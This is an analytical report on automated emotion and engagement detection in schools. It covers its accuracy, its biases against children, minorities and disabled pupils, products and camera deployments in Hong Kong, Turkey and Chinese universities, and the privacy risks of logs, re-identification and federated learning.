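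About 90% of the students smiled while frustrated, although they reported strong frustration afterwards. Only about 10% of the people acting frustrated smiled. The researchers then used five kinds of classifier to sort the clips into frustration, delight and neutral, based on the face and voice. The best accuracy was 88% on the acted clips and 48% on the natural ones, where always answering "neutral" would have scored 38%.

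The students were alone in the room, so they weren't smiling to be polite. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people treat a computer somewhat like a social partner, or that smiling helps them cope. Their participants were adults, the two groups had different people in them, and explaining yourself to a camera is more like a conversation than doing sums in silence, so the 90% figure shouldn't be applied to a ten-year-old with a tablet. It does show that a correctly measured smile can accompany the feeling a tutor most wants to detect.

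The researchers tested whether software could tell the two kinds of smile apart, using 20 smiles from people struggling with the form and 14 from people watching a funny video of a baby. The best program, which used the way each smile rose and fell, got 92% right. Ten human judges averaged 69% and recognised only about half of the frustrated smiles.

This is promising because it suggests that some apparent errors of the second kind come from ignoring how a movement unfolds. But 92% is probably too high. The frustrated smiles lasted about 7 seconds on average and the delighted ones about 14, and the program padded shorter clips with zeros to make them all the same length, so it may have sorted the smiles partly by duration. The test also held out one clip at a time rather than one person at a time, so the training data could include another smile from the same face.

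Even professional actors often don't make the textbook expressions when they portray emotions. Le Mau and colleagues studied 604 photographs of actors portraying detailed scenes, such as a biker who sees a Porsche back into his motorcycle. Volunteers rated which of 13 emotions each scene would evoke. The actors made the expected faces with moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise. When other volunteers rated the faces, the emotions they inferred changed with the scene they were given. Actors want audiences to understand them, so if the textbook faces were the natural way to convey emotions, they should appear often in these photographs.

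Expressions in many training collections may be clear largely because of the instructions given to the people making them. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants showed the target emotions clearly when they worked from photographs of expressions, but showed only happiness and surprise clearly when they worked from a description of an emotional situation.

In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that the field has confused three questions: what faces people make when they feel something, how accurately others infer the feeling, and how others respond to the face regardless of the feeling. This distinction helps in judging claims about classroom software. Whitehill's labellers rated how engaged students appeared, which concerns the third question. A company that sold a detector based on such ratings as a measure of what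 students feel would be claiming to answer the second.

### Concentration that looks like displeasure

A frown of concentration is probably the expression most often misread in a classroom, because pupils spend much of their time concentrating. People misread it too, especially if a researcher limits their choices. Barrett and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had to choose among the basic emotions called a scowling face "angry". When the researchers supplied a story about determination or puzzlement, people called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled".

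Most ready-made software is limited to a few labels, like the people with the short list. If its categories are the six basic emotions and neutral, it can't correctly label a frowning child who is thinking hard, however well it measures her brow. Adding a category for concentration would help only if concentrating faces differ from frustrated ones. Sometimes the difference will be in the exercise on the screen, which RoboTutor's judges used when they changed their minds.

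Some facial movements may have no emotional meaning. Babies raise their eyebrows, part of the textbook expression of surprise, when they open their mouths, because one movement triggers the other. They also draw their brows together, part of the textbook expression of sadness, when they lift their heads to look at something. Schoolchildren have far more control over their faces than babies, but a child craning over a tablet on a desk might well make similar movements.

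### Faces made for an audience

Children learn early to show a feeling they don't have. Barrett and colleagues recount an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole in which preschool children completed a task and received a beautifully wrapped present that turned out to be something like broken sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult who gave it to them, but they also kept their eyes down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the present.

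A detector that measured only the mouth and cheeks would have recorded delight. One that also measured head position might have done better, and one that also processed the children's words might have done better still, though it would have had to record what they said. Pupils also have plenty of reasons to smile when they aren't happy. A boy who can't do the exercise may grin at his neighbour to avoid looking stupid.

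People also show less on their faces when nobody is there to respond. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other showed the full smile, with raised cheeks, that many people regard as the sign of real happiness. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported feeling. A pupil working alone on a tablet is more like a fighter who isn't interacting with the audience. She may be delighted to have solved a problem but show nothing until she turns away from the camera to tell a friend.

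Pupils can fake attention more easily than delight. Whitehill and colleagues told their labellers to count any look around the room, or at another person, as the lowest level of engagement. A head that didn't tilt sideways was the best single predictor of the highest level. A pupil who discovers this can earn a good score by sitting straight and staring at the screen while thinking about something else. Liu's team found slightly less off-task behaviour on days with human observers in the room. If a camera's score affected marks or reports to parents, pupils would have a stronger motive to perform, and accuracy figures from studies with nothing at stake would no longer apply.

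Apparent engagement has some connection with test scores. For 21 of Whitehill's students, the share of pictures that people had labelled "very engaged" correlated with the test score before the training session (0.57) and after it (0.47), but had no significant correlation with how much a student improved. Perhaps students who were already good at the game looked more absorbed in it. The sample was small and nearly everybody was well motivated, so a link with learning could still turn up in an ordinary school.

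### Younger faces

Most of the evidence so far comes from adults, and there are two reasons to expect larger errors with children. Children's faces have different proportions from the adult faces on which developers usually train the software, so it measures their facial movements less accurately. Children may also express feelings differently, in which case the software could infer the wrong feeling even from a perfect measurement.

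Howard, Zhang and Horvitz (2017), in *Addressing Bias in Machine Learning Algorithms*, studied the effect of training emotion-recognition systems on adult faces. They added a classifier specialised for children's faces to an online emotion-recognition service of the kind app developers can rent. The average recognition rate rose by 17.3% overall, and by 41.5% for the emotion that had been hardest to recognise in children. These gains suggest that part of the problem is a shortage of children in the training data, which developers can fix. They don't show that the children felt the labelled emotions, so the improvement may not reduce errors in inferring feelings from faces.

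The coding of facial movements is also based on adults. Researchers drew up a separate scheme for infants, and only three of its 19 expressions for negative emotions matched the adult versions. By school age, children's faces are much closer to adult ones, but what an expression means can still change with age. For example, Grafsgaard's team found that smiling was associated with different things in middle-school and college students.

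### Ethnicity and culture

When Whitehill and colleagues moved their engagement detector from 26 Black students to eight Asian American or white students, the AUC dropped slightly for the most robust of their three methods. For the other two, the average AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.65 and from 0.73 to 0.59. The method that started at 0.71 used face-measuring software trained on hundreds to thousands of people, so a large training set for the measurements did not prevent the drop.

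Averages also hide the mistakes that would matter most to a student. The researchers combined the detectors into a program that gave every picture one of four levels, and compared its output with people's ratings:

| People's rating | Program's output | Black students | Asian American and white students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very engaged | Not engaged at all | 4% | 13% |
| Engaged | Not engaged at all | 3% | 15% |
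| Not engaged at all | Very engaged | 10% | 15% |

The program was three to five times as likely to give an engaged student the lowest possible rating in the group it had not trained on as in the group it had. Its kappa was 0.23 in the untrained group and 0.42 in the trained one, so it did better than chance in both, but its ratings of individual students were unreliable.

Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the groups differed in more than ethnicity. They attended different universities, and some of the game's settings had changed. The test also ran in only one direction, so it doesn't show how a detector trained mainly on white students would perform on Black students, which is the more likely situation in practice. Whitehill and colleagues mention that face detectors of the time often failed to find faces with dark skin, and when that first step fails, the later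 steps have no data. The larger Physics Playground study found no consistent drop in performance across its two broad ethnic groups, though it had little data on the rarer states.

Culture, unlike skin colour, can change how people move their faces. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, facial movements largely had the same meaning in each region, but many expressions were more nuanced in Japan than in North America and Europe. A detector that applied a threshold set on American faces to everyone would then miss more feelings among Japanese pupils, even if it measured every face equally well. A local threshold might prevent many of these misses.

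Local thresholds won't help where people attach a different meaning to the same face. Western textbooks, for instance, label a wide-eyed, gasping face as fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as a threat. In Tanzania, Hadza hunter-gatherers heard short emotional stories and picked a face to match each one. They chose the expected face more often than chance only when the alternative differed from it in pleasantness. Those who had been to school or spoke Swahili chose the expected face more consistently.

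These studies tested how people interpret posed faces, and Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous expressions during emotions in a small, remote society. Still, the findings are consistent with RoboTutor's in the same country, where judges agreed more on pleasant, unpleasant and neutral than on named states, and more within a group than across cultures. Pleasantness seems to be the part of an expression that people interpret most consistently across cultures.

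### Disability and facial difference

Software that compares a child with an average face will tend to do worst on children whose faces or movements are unusual. Barrett and colleagues discuss a review of 21 studies, which found that people born blind make much the same spontaneous expressions as sighted people. But they often move their heads and eyes in additional ways, partly to hear better. Engagement detectors rely heavily on head position and gaze, so a blind pupil who is listening closely could get a low score all day.

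Many autistic children look away to listen, and some show their feelings less on their faces, or in ways other people find hard to interpret. A detector trained on their non-autistic classmates could easily record them as bored. If the observers who labelled the test data misjudged autistic children in the same way, a standard accuracy test would count the detector's mistakes as correct.

Hoque and colleagues note that autistic people in therapy learn to look for particular features that signal an emotion, and they give the hypothetical example of a rule that raised lip corners and cheeks mean delight. A person who followed that rule would have mistaken the students' smiles over the broken form for delight, and so would software built on the same rule.

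For a child with paralysis on one side of the face, the errors start with the measurement. Subtracting the child's usual expression, as OpenFace does, can remove a permanent droop from the measurements, but it can't add a movement that the muscles don't make, so half of her smile will still be missing. Facial muscles also vary among people without such a condition, and some people lack parts of them altogether.

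An overall accuracy figure can hide all of this. If a detector is wrong about one pupil in a class of 30 in every time window, accuracy for the whole class falls by at most 3.3 percentage points. A developer would need to test enough disabled children to report their results separately. Even "disabled" is too broad a group, because a detector might work for a deaf child and fail for one with cerebral palsy.

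### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft once sold emotion inference as a general service. Barrett and colleagues quote its website as describing the emotions it inferred as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022 the company announced it would withdraw the feature from its face-analysis service, along with estimates of characteristics such as age and gender. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using these features. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, the difficulty of inferring feelings from faces in a way that holds across uses, regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns.

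The company had plenty of data and computing power, but its reasons went beyond measurement, and more training pictures would not have resolved the first of them. The decision also undermines any school supplier's claim that universal expressions are settled science.

But Microsoft was deciding what to sell to the general public, and it did not present the withdrawal as the result of a new accuracy test. It kept the technology for limited uses, including Seeing AI, its app that describes surroundings to blind people. Affectiva's software and OpenFace 3.0, both described in 2025 papers, still output emotions, so a school app can offer the same kind of inference without Microsoft's service.

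## What schools and tutoring programs do with the result

Suppose the girl adding fractions frowns in concentration and the software labels her "confused". The harm from this mistake depends on how the label is used. If a developer averages readings from several hundred pupils to find badly explained exercises, her label makes almost no difference. If the tutoring program responds to it, she gets a hint she didn't need, perhaps seconds before she would have solved the problem herself. If her tile changes colour on a live display, the teacher may walk over and interrupt her. If the school keeps the label and later uses it to grade or discipline her, it can count against her when nobody remembers what she was doing.

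| Use | What goes in | What people see | What a false alert costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving lessons afterwards | Readings from many pupils, matched to points in the lesson | The developer or teacher sees where readings changed; pupils see nothing | Time spent rewriting a passage that was fine |
| Automatic response | One pupil's latest readings | The pupil sees a hint, a message or a different problem | An interruption, or a lost chance to work it out alone |
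| Live display | The latest readings of everyone in the class | The teacher sees a colour or symbol for each pupil | A needless visit or warning, and less time for other pupils |
| Grading or discipline | One pupil's readings over weeks or months | Staff, and perhaps parents, see a score or report | A lower mark or a punishment that is hard to contest |

A school can move from one use to another without changing the camera or the software. Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, said in Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022) that a teacher or administrator can use a system to judge students even if its developers don't intend that.

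### Improving lessons afterwards

D'Mello (2021), in *Improving student engagement in and with digital learning technologies*, recommends two uses for automated measures of engagement. The first is to find the parts of a lesson where students lose interest, so that developers can revise them. A weak detector does the least harm in this use, because averaging over many students cancels much of the random error. The second is to re-engage students during the lesson. D'Mello advises against using these measures to evaluate students or teachers, because the measures are imperfect and engagement depends partly on things neither group controls.

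However, D'Mello reports no trial in which students learned more from lessons revised this way. A fair trial would also have to compare the camera with quiz answers. If most of a class gets the same question wrong, the explanation probably needs work, and a school can learn this without filming students.

Tools meant for reviewing lessons can also collect far more than a review needs. Synced (2020) describes EmotionCues, which analyses classroom video to help improve teaching. It uses face recognition and tracks changes in each student's emotional state, but a lecturer looking for the dull part of a lecture needs only the class average for each minute. Its developers tested it at a Hong Kong university and a Japanese kindergarten, and it did better on obvious emotions such as joy.

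### Automatic responses

A tutoring program can offer a hint when a student seems confused, or a break, a choice of activity or a different level of difficulty when she seems bored. It can also do nothing, which is often right. Frustration in a hard educational game, for instance, may mean that the player is engaged.

The case for responding to boredom rests partly on a meta-analysis of 29 studies and 19,052 students, cited by D'Mello, which found a correlation of −0.24 between boredom and academic results. This doesn't establish that relieving boredom would raise results, because failing may itself make students bored.

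Several tutoring systems have improved learning by responding to a student's state. Most of the tests that D’Mello reviews used an eye tracker or speech rather than facial expressions:

| System | What it detected | How it responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze Tutor | Eyes off the tutor and the picture for five seconds | Remarks such as "Snap out of it" | Attention returned and learning improved, in preliminary results |
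| UNC-ITSPOKE | Uncertainty in spoken answers | Extra explanation after an answer that was right but unsure | Slightly more learning, but not significantly |
| Eye-mind reader, first version | Gaze patterns typical of mind wandering while reading | Factual questions and a chance to reread | Smaller losses in comprehension, in specific cases |
| Eye-mind reader, later version | The same | Questions that asked for an explanation | Better retention a week later |

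The researchers changed the last system because its factual questions had encouraged students to look for keywords. A system's response can therefore do harm even if its detector is accurate.

Affective AutoTutor is more relevant here because it also used students' faces. D'Mello and colleagues tested it with college students in a laboratory, comparing it with a version that ignored feelings. Students who knew little about the topic learned more from the affective version, but only in their second session, and students who knew more did not benefit. RoboTutor's researchers only detected emotions, so their work provides no such evidence for young children on tablets.

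False alerts could easily cancel any benefit. With the Physics Playground boredom detector, a program that checked once a minute would raise about 17 alerts in a 45-minute lesson, and 16 would be wrong. If each one triggered a 20-second message, the student would lose more than five minutes. A program with a detector this weak would have to respond in ways that barely interrupt the student, such as making a hint button slightly more visible.

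Developers can also predict how a student will do on a problem without first inferring an emotion. Joshi (2019) trained classifiers on video of students' faces to predict, just after a student began a maths problem, whether the attempt would succeed. A tutoring program could use that prediction to offer help without identifying whether the student was confused or frustrated. Developers would still need to run a trial to find out whether the help improved learning.

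### Intel's trial of a live display

The most relevant classroom trial tested a display for the teacher. *Investigating the Impact of a Real-time, Multimodal Student Engagement Analytics Technology* (Aslan and colleagues, 2019) followed one teacher and two classes in Turkey for a semester. Both classes used a self-paced maths platform during lessons, but only one class had Intel's system.

The system combined webcam video of the student's face with her activity on the platform and the web addresses she visited. It estimated whether she was on task and whether she was bored, satisfied or confused, then merged these estimates into one score. The teacher saw the score as green, yellow or red and decided how to respond, usually by warning the student aloud, encouraging her, giving an explanation or hint, or watching her screen more closely.

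Aslan and colleagues found that the teacher gave students significantly more help with their work and students were less bored. In interviews, the teacher reported finding it easier to monitor individual needs in a large class, and students said they got attention when they needed it. Over the 16 weeks, the class with the display also had higher learning gains, but the difference was not statistically significant.

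The two classes had only 37 students between them. If they were about equal in size, the standard error of the difference between their averages was

√(1/18 + 1/19) ≈ 0.33

standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, the true effect would have to be about 2.8 times as large, or 0.92 standard deviations, which would be enormous for a teaching aid. The trial therefore can't distinguish a useful improvement in learning from none at all.

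More students in the same two classes would have helped somewhat, but with one class in each condition, any other difference between the classes, such as the time of day or a few disruptive students, could still have produced the result. The teacher also knew which class had the display and may have made more effort there.

Even a convincing gain would not show that measuring faces was necessary, because the activity logs alone might have been enough. To find out what the camera adds, researchers would need a third group of classes with a display based only on the logs. The report's most useful finding may be that the teacher acted on the display, because a display can't help if teachers ignore it.

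A less accurate display would be much harder to use. In a class of 30, the Physics Playground boredom detector would mark about 11 students as bored at any moment, about 10 of them wrongly. Intel's system may well have done better, since its on-task detector had an F1 score of 0.82 in other tests. A teacher can look up and overrule a red tile, but mistaken green tiles are harder to correct because the teacher has no reason to check on those students. Developers are still building such displays. *Integrating multi-modal learning analytics dashboard in K-12 education* (Possaghi, Vesin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses sensor data such as facial expressions and heart rate.

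### Products that use the student's own camera

4 Little Trees, made by the Hong Kong start-up Find Solution AI, uses the camera on a pupil's own computer or tablet to measure points on her face. Viola Lam, a former teacher, launched it in 2017 because she had not known that some pupils were struggling until their exam results arrived. CNN (2021) reported that the number of Hong Kong schools using it grew from 34 to 83 over a year in which the pandemic moved many lessons online. Schools paid $10 to $49 per pupil for each course. It is unclear how many still use it.

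Pupils do tests and homework on the platform while the software identifies emotions including happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear. It also records their marks and how long they take to answer, reports on their strengths, weaknesses and motivation, and forecasts their grades. The product therefore helps pupils as they study and also keeps a lasting record of them. A teacher who believes a low forecast may expect less of the pupil, which is more harmful than an unnecessary hint. CNN doesn't establish whether the emotion readings affect the forecasts.

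According to Lam, pupils who have used 4 Little Trees do 10% better in exams. Lam gives no comparison group, and schools that buy such software may differ from those that don't. The platform also sets and marks exercises suited to each pupil, so any real gain could come from the extra practice alone. Ka Tim Chu, a vice principal whose school used the platform, valued it partly because it saved him work setting and marking exercises.

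In April 2022 Protocol reported that Intel and Classroom Technologies planned to combine Intel's detector with Class, a virtual classroom that runs on top of Zoom. The detector would use the student's computer camera and information about the current task to infer boredom, distraction or confusion. Michael Chasen, who ran Classroom Technologies, expected to test it with a college. Intel called the work a research proof of concept and said it had no near-term plans for a product. It is unclear whether the college test took place. The EU has since banned most systems of this kind from schools.

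Class was already on sale as ordinary virtual classroom software, and the emotion detector was a proposed addition. Later summaries made the partnership sound more advanced than it was. Privacy International's *Psychologist-trained emotion detection software* calls the facial analysis system itself "Class", and Digital Futures Commission's *Automated empathy in education* describes Intel as helping to develop Class.

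One teacher in Intel's earlier classroom tests said the system had revealed emotional difficulties that the teacher could not have anticipated. Angela Dancey, who teaches first-year English at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Protocol she would refuse to use it. Her students' faces rarely show when they haven't understood, even in person, so she asks them to write down the "muddiest point" of the lesson and then discusses it with the class. This takes a few minutes, and she learns what they didn't understand, which a confusion alert would not show.

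### Wall cameras in Hangzhou and Nanjing

In 2018 Hangzhou No. 11 High School, in eastern China, drew international attention for a wall-camera system. According to press reports at the time, the system scanned the class about every 30 seconds and classified pupils' activities, such as reading or writing, and their expressions, such as happy or angry. It could alert the teacher to pupils it classed as inattentive. It is unclear whether the school still uses it.

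Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) reports that pupils at one Chinese school knew little about the cameras in their classroom. Nearly all the pupils the reporter spoke to didn't know why the school had sampled their faces, because their teacher hadn't told them. One guessed that the cameras were there to check their behaviour. Another, Jason, had learned about the system from a photo on social media and was trying to work out what each camera did.

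The November 2026 dispute over Nanjing University's "heads-up rate" concerned the use of room cameras to track university students' head position, not their emotions. The system covers 113 classrooms and lecture halls and cost 31.5 million yuan, or about US$4.6 million according to The Star's *Debate erupts over China university’s US$4.6m smart system tracking ‘head-raising rates’* (2026). China Digital Times reports that, besides students' posture, the system can track whether the lecturer is standing, sitting or walking about, and flag "sensitive words".

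The anger arose from a possible link to marks. According to *一流学府何必强求抬头率？* (Shen, 2026), a teacher told a class group that attendance data from the system would directly affect their coursework and participation marks, and in serious cases could bar them from the exam. This threat concerned attendance, not the heads-up rate, but students had seen both figures in the same screenshot. Caixin reports that on 4 November the university denied any link between attendance data and marks. The university had dropped the heads-up rate and planned only to try out attendance counts that term.

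The screenshot's heads-up rate of 92.63% looks more exact than it is. With 95 students present, it means the system counted 88 raised heads. Each student changes the figure by about one percentage point, so misjudging five people at the back of the hall would put the rate off by about five points.

Time Weekly's *南大智慧教室不采集人脸，“以学生为本”别等花完3152万元才说* (2026) asked why the university, given its answer, had bought the functions at all. The tender documents mention the heads-up rate three times and use the word for "face" eight times. They list 115 media units at 7,000 yuan each, with built-in face detection, face recognition and heads-up counting. These units account for under 3% of the contract, although other equipment in it can also detect or recognise faces. The university can therefore drop the heads-up rate and keep nearly everything else it paid for, such as better recording and live streaming.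 But it also keeps the equipment that calculates the rate, and Time Weekly found no document showing clearly who decides whether to switch such functions on.

China Pharmaceutical University, also in Nanjing, caused a similar argument in 2019 when it tried face recognition for attendance and classroom discipline. A senior education ministry official soon urged schools to be very cautious with the technology. Even so, Nanchang University bought cameras with face recognition in 2024 to catch students sleeping or using their phones in class. Several other universities have systems that measure attendance, how many students have their heads raised, or how full the front rows are.

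### Performed attention and trust

Critics of the Nanjing system predict that students will fake attention. Shen expects some to sit up and raise their heads just to protect their marks. Nobody has measured whether this happens at Nanjing.

A measured increase in attention could mean that students are acting attentive for the camera. *大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控* (He, 2026) mentions a Chinese university that claimed a 16% rise in attendance and a 14% rise in attention after it introduced cameras. The figures have no comparison group, so a new attendance rule or more interesting courses could also have caused the rise.

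Liu and colleagues found a slight drop in off-task behaviour when human observers were in the room, which is the closest measured effect to that of a camera. Students might get used to a permanent camera within a few weeks, but a short study can't show whether they do.

The evidence on trust is mixed and mostly anecdotal. Privacy International reports critics' worry that Intel's system could damage relationships between teachers and students. Interviews from the Turkish trial suggest the opposite, but that trial was a small research project with one teacher, and its display helped students get attention. Students under constant monitoring at Chinese universities have described a strong feeling of being watched, according to China News Weekly's *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026), but these accounts don't show how common the feeling is. Trust probably depends largely on whether students expect help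 or punishment when the camera flags them.

### When the figures judge the teacher

A display meant to help a teacher can also be used against her. Dancey worried that a university might use low "engagement" scores from Intel's system when she applied for promotion or tenure. Some Chinese universities already judge lecturers by how many students look up, though they use human inspectors instead of cameras.

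At Wuhan University's School of Urban Design, attendance and heads-up rates make up 30% of the assessment of classroom teaching, excluding major teaching achievements. Lecturers who finish in the bottom ten twice in a row can't lead a course the next term. A lecturer at a university in Henan told China News Weekly that inspectors visit every class and that the college posts low heads-up rates in a staff chat group, which embarrasses people but doesn't affect their awards. Cameras would make such checks cheaper and constant, but they wouldn't make heads-up rates a better measure of teaching.

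A philosophy lecturer interviewed by the magazine estimated that only about 10% of his students keep their heads up throughout a class. He wasn't worried, because his own classmates' favorite teacher had got about the same. Other lecturers feared that students would give them worse ratings at the end of term if they enforced attention more strictly, so they could lose out either way.

One leading university in Shaanxi put cameras in all its multimedia classrooms several years ago, but an associate professor who helps run undergraduate teaching there said it keeps the figures out of staff appraisals, promotions and students' marks. It uses the figures only to study how classes are going, and judges lecturers mainly by students' ratings and whether they complete their courses.

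## Where the images and inferences go

In a 45-minute lesson, a tablet camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 81,000 pictures of one child. The app may delete each of them within a fraction of a second, but by then it has usually derived other data from them. The table follows one possible design, in which an outside company supplies the app and the teacher has a live dashboard:

| Stage | Who can see it | How long it may last | What it could reveal |
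|---|---|---|---|
| Camera permission | The pupil and whoever manages the tablet | Until somebody changes the setting | Which apps can film |
| Video frames | Nobody, or the company's staff if the app uploads them | A fraction of a second, or years | The child's face, the room and other people |
| Facial measurements | The same | Seconds, or years | Facial movements, and possibly who the child is |
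| Inferred state | The tutoring program | Seconds, unless the app logs it | A guess about a feeling |
| Dashboard | The teacher and anyone who can see the screen | Usually the lesson | Which named pupils seem bored or confused |
| Log | Teachers, administrators, perhaps parents | A term, or the child's whole time at school | Patterns over months |
| Company's copy | The company's staff and subcontractors | The length of the contract, or longer | The same patterns, for pupils at many schools |
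| Backup | Technicians, or a thief | Weeks or years after someone deletes the original | Whatever the system had copied |

On some managed devices, an administrator can give an app permission to use the camera in advance for every pupil, whereas an adult who installs an app on her own phone can refuse it.

Deleting a pupil's data from one place often leaves a copy in another. If a teacher deletes a pupil's entries in March, the company's February backup still contains them, and restoring that backup after a fault brings them back. According to StateScoop's *Stronger privacy protections are needed for digital education, report says*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found after two years of research that schools were holding students' data indefinitely. That research is old and covered educational technology in general.

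### Measurements can identify a child

Facial measurements take up so little space that a company has almost no financial reason to delete them. Google's 52 facial-movement scores, at four bytes each and 30 updates a second, come to about 17 megabytes for a 45-minute lesson. *Blendshapes GHUM* (2023), a Google paper, reports that speed for mobile phones.

Facial movements can identify a person. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) reviews the evidence, starting with an experiment in which Hill and Johnston animated a neutral computer-drawn head with the movements of real faces. The movements alone were enough to tell individuals apart. Later systems identified people from the kind of scores that animate avatars. In *FacialMotionID*, Castro, Hanisch and colleagues (2025) studied the risk of being identified this way for users of mixed-reality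 headsets.

Head movement, which tablet apps also measure, can be just as revealing. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023), researchers trained software on five minutes of head and hand movement from each of 55,541 people. The software then identified the right person 94% of the time from 100 seconds of movement and 73% from ten seconds.

Storing fewer numbers doesn't necessarily prevent people from being identified. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) tested how well software could identify people from the outputs of a gaze-estimating model. The software was correct in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the form of the output. The researchers did not have data from separate sessions for each person, so the software may have matched where people happened to look that day rather than a lasting habit.

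Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Privacy*, came across a similar effect with a network trained only to detect glasses. The numbers it produced for 15 people watching online lectures formed 15 clusters, one for each person. These people had filmed themselves in their own rooms, so background and lighting may explain some of the separation.

None of these studies tested schoolchildren on tablets, and a face that often leaves the frame should be harder to identify. But finding one child in a class of 30 is much easier than finding one person among 55,541.

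If the company removes the names from logged-in students' records and treats the remaining measurements as anonymous, those measurements could still identify a child. Anyone with that file and one named recording of a girl adding fractions could compare the two and might find her records for the whole term.

### A term of "disengaged" entries

An app that logs a state every ten seconds, in four 45-minute lessons a week for 12 weeks, would make 12,960 entries for each pupil. The off-task detector in the Physics Playground study wrongly flagged 18% of the windows in which students were working. At that rate, a pupil who worked throughout every lesson would finish the term with about 2,300 "disengaged" entries.

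Accurate emotion entries may show that a boy lost interest in everything in October, a possible sign of depression, bullying or trouble at home. A teacher or psychologist may also believe entries that are wrong, because thousands of them with exact times look like careful observation.

Deleting the video protects the boy's privacy but makes the log harder to challenge. His parents can't show that he was frowning in concentration on 14 October if the video no longer exists. A school could avoid this problem by deleting the inferred states as soon as the lesson ends.

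Some systems need to store information about each child to work well. A program that subtracts a pupil's usual expression has to store that expression or work it out again every lesson. The stored version is a small profile of her face, and it gets more precise the longer she uses the tablet.

### Processing on the tablet

With on-device processing, the tablet analyses the pictures itself:

1. The camera places a picture in the tablet's memory.
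2. The measuring software converts it into scores, and a later picture overwrites it.
3. The classifier turns the scores into a state.
4. The tutoring program responds.
5. The app deletes the state, stores it on the tablet or sends it to the school.

A company can truthfully advertise on-device processing whether its app sends nothing from the tablet or sends a named child's inferred emotional state to a dashboard every ten seconds. Schools therefore need to ask what data leaves the tablet, including in error reports, and whether an update could change that.

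### Federated learning

On-device processing concerns how an app uses a finished model. *Federated learning* is a way of training the model without collecting everybody's recordings in one place:

1. A server sends the same model to every tablet.
2. Each tablet trains its copy on its own pupil's data.
3. The tablets send back the model's changed *weights*, the numbers that determine its output.
4. The server averages the weights, sends out the new model and starts again.

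The usual average gives more influence to tablets with more data. If one tablet has 100 clips and ends up with a weight of 0.40, and another has 300 clips and a weight of 0.60, the new weight is

(100 × 0.40 + 300 × 0.60) / 400 = 0.55

The weights can reveal what was in a video even though the server never receives it. Suppose a tablet trains a very simple model on a single clip, with a brow measurement of 2.2 and a smile measurement of 0.3. In each training step, the weight for a measurement changes by the learning rate times the model's error times that measurement, and a separate constant changes by the learning rate times the error. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 0.6, the changes are 0.132, 0.018 and 0.06. Anyone who receives them can divide the first two by the third to get the child's exact measurements, 2.2 and 0.3.

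Real networks are more complicated and train on many clips at once, which makes this much harder, though not always impossible. Developers can add random noise to the updates, which makes the model somewhat less accurate, or use cryptography that lets the server calculate only the total of the updates. Ordinary encryption protects the updates from eavesdroppers in transit, but whoever runs the server can still read them.

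Labelling the emotions is also difficult, because outside judges can't watch a video that never leaves the tablet. The app can ask pupils what they feel, which has all the weaknesses of self-report, or use pseudo-labels predicted by a model.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested whether federated learning makes detectors less accurate. They used five existing collections of videos of people reading or watching lectures on a screen, and tested on people whose videos they had left out of training. The table compares training on pooled data with the standard federated method:

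| Collection and task | F1 by chance | F1, pooled data | F1, federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, mind wandering | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Korea, mind wandering | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Germany, mind wandering | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| EngageNet, disengagement | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DAiSEE, boredom | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Federated learning did about as well as pooling the data, and sometimes slightly better. The small differences mean little because the test groups were small. The Korean collection's test group was 10% of its 15 participants, which is one or two people. The boredom detector was almost useless with either method, so a school could protect its pupils' data and still gain almost nothing from using it.

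The researchers simulated the separate devices on a server that held all the data, so their results are evidence about the method's accuracy but don't show how well it would protect privacy in a real school.

### The Moodle study

Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora (2025), in *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, put such a system into use. It ran through Moodle, an online learning platform, on phones, tablets and laptops owned by 150 university students in Ecuador, aged 18 to 25. The system analysed the students' faces, voices and writing, and combined the results to infer one emotion.

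The paper reports a precision of 87%, meaning that 87% of the emotions the system assigned were right. The results for individual emotions don't obviously add up to that:

| Emotion | Precision |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 90% |
| Motivation | 87% |
| Stress | 85% |
| Sadness | 83% |
| Frustration | 80% |
| Anxiety | 78% |

The plain average is 84%. An average weighted by how often each emotion occurred could reach 87% if most cases were happiness or motivation.

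The figure combines results from faces, voices and writing, which is a more serious problem for a school considering tablet cameras. Of the six emotions, the facial part of the system was designed to detect only happiness and sadness. Stress came from the voice, and motivation, anxiety and frustration came from writing. Two experts also checked 120 cases by hand, but only for what the system had inferred from text. They agreed with it about 85% of the time on happiness and 70% on anxiety.

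The 15% rise in participation comes from comparing a semester before the system was introduced with one after. Average participation, based on forum activity, submitted assignments and requests for feedback, rose from 67.5% to 77.6%, and average grades rose 12%, from 71.2% to 79.7%. There was no comparison group, so different courses, easier marking or keener teachers could have produced the same changes. The system also sent students encouraging messages, which might have increased activity even if it had picked the messages at random.

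Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no significance tests and that their results don't establish a cause. In their conclusion, they still credit the system with a "measurable impact on student outcomes". The design supports the weaker claim that participation was higher in the semester with the system than in the one before.

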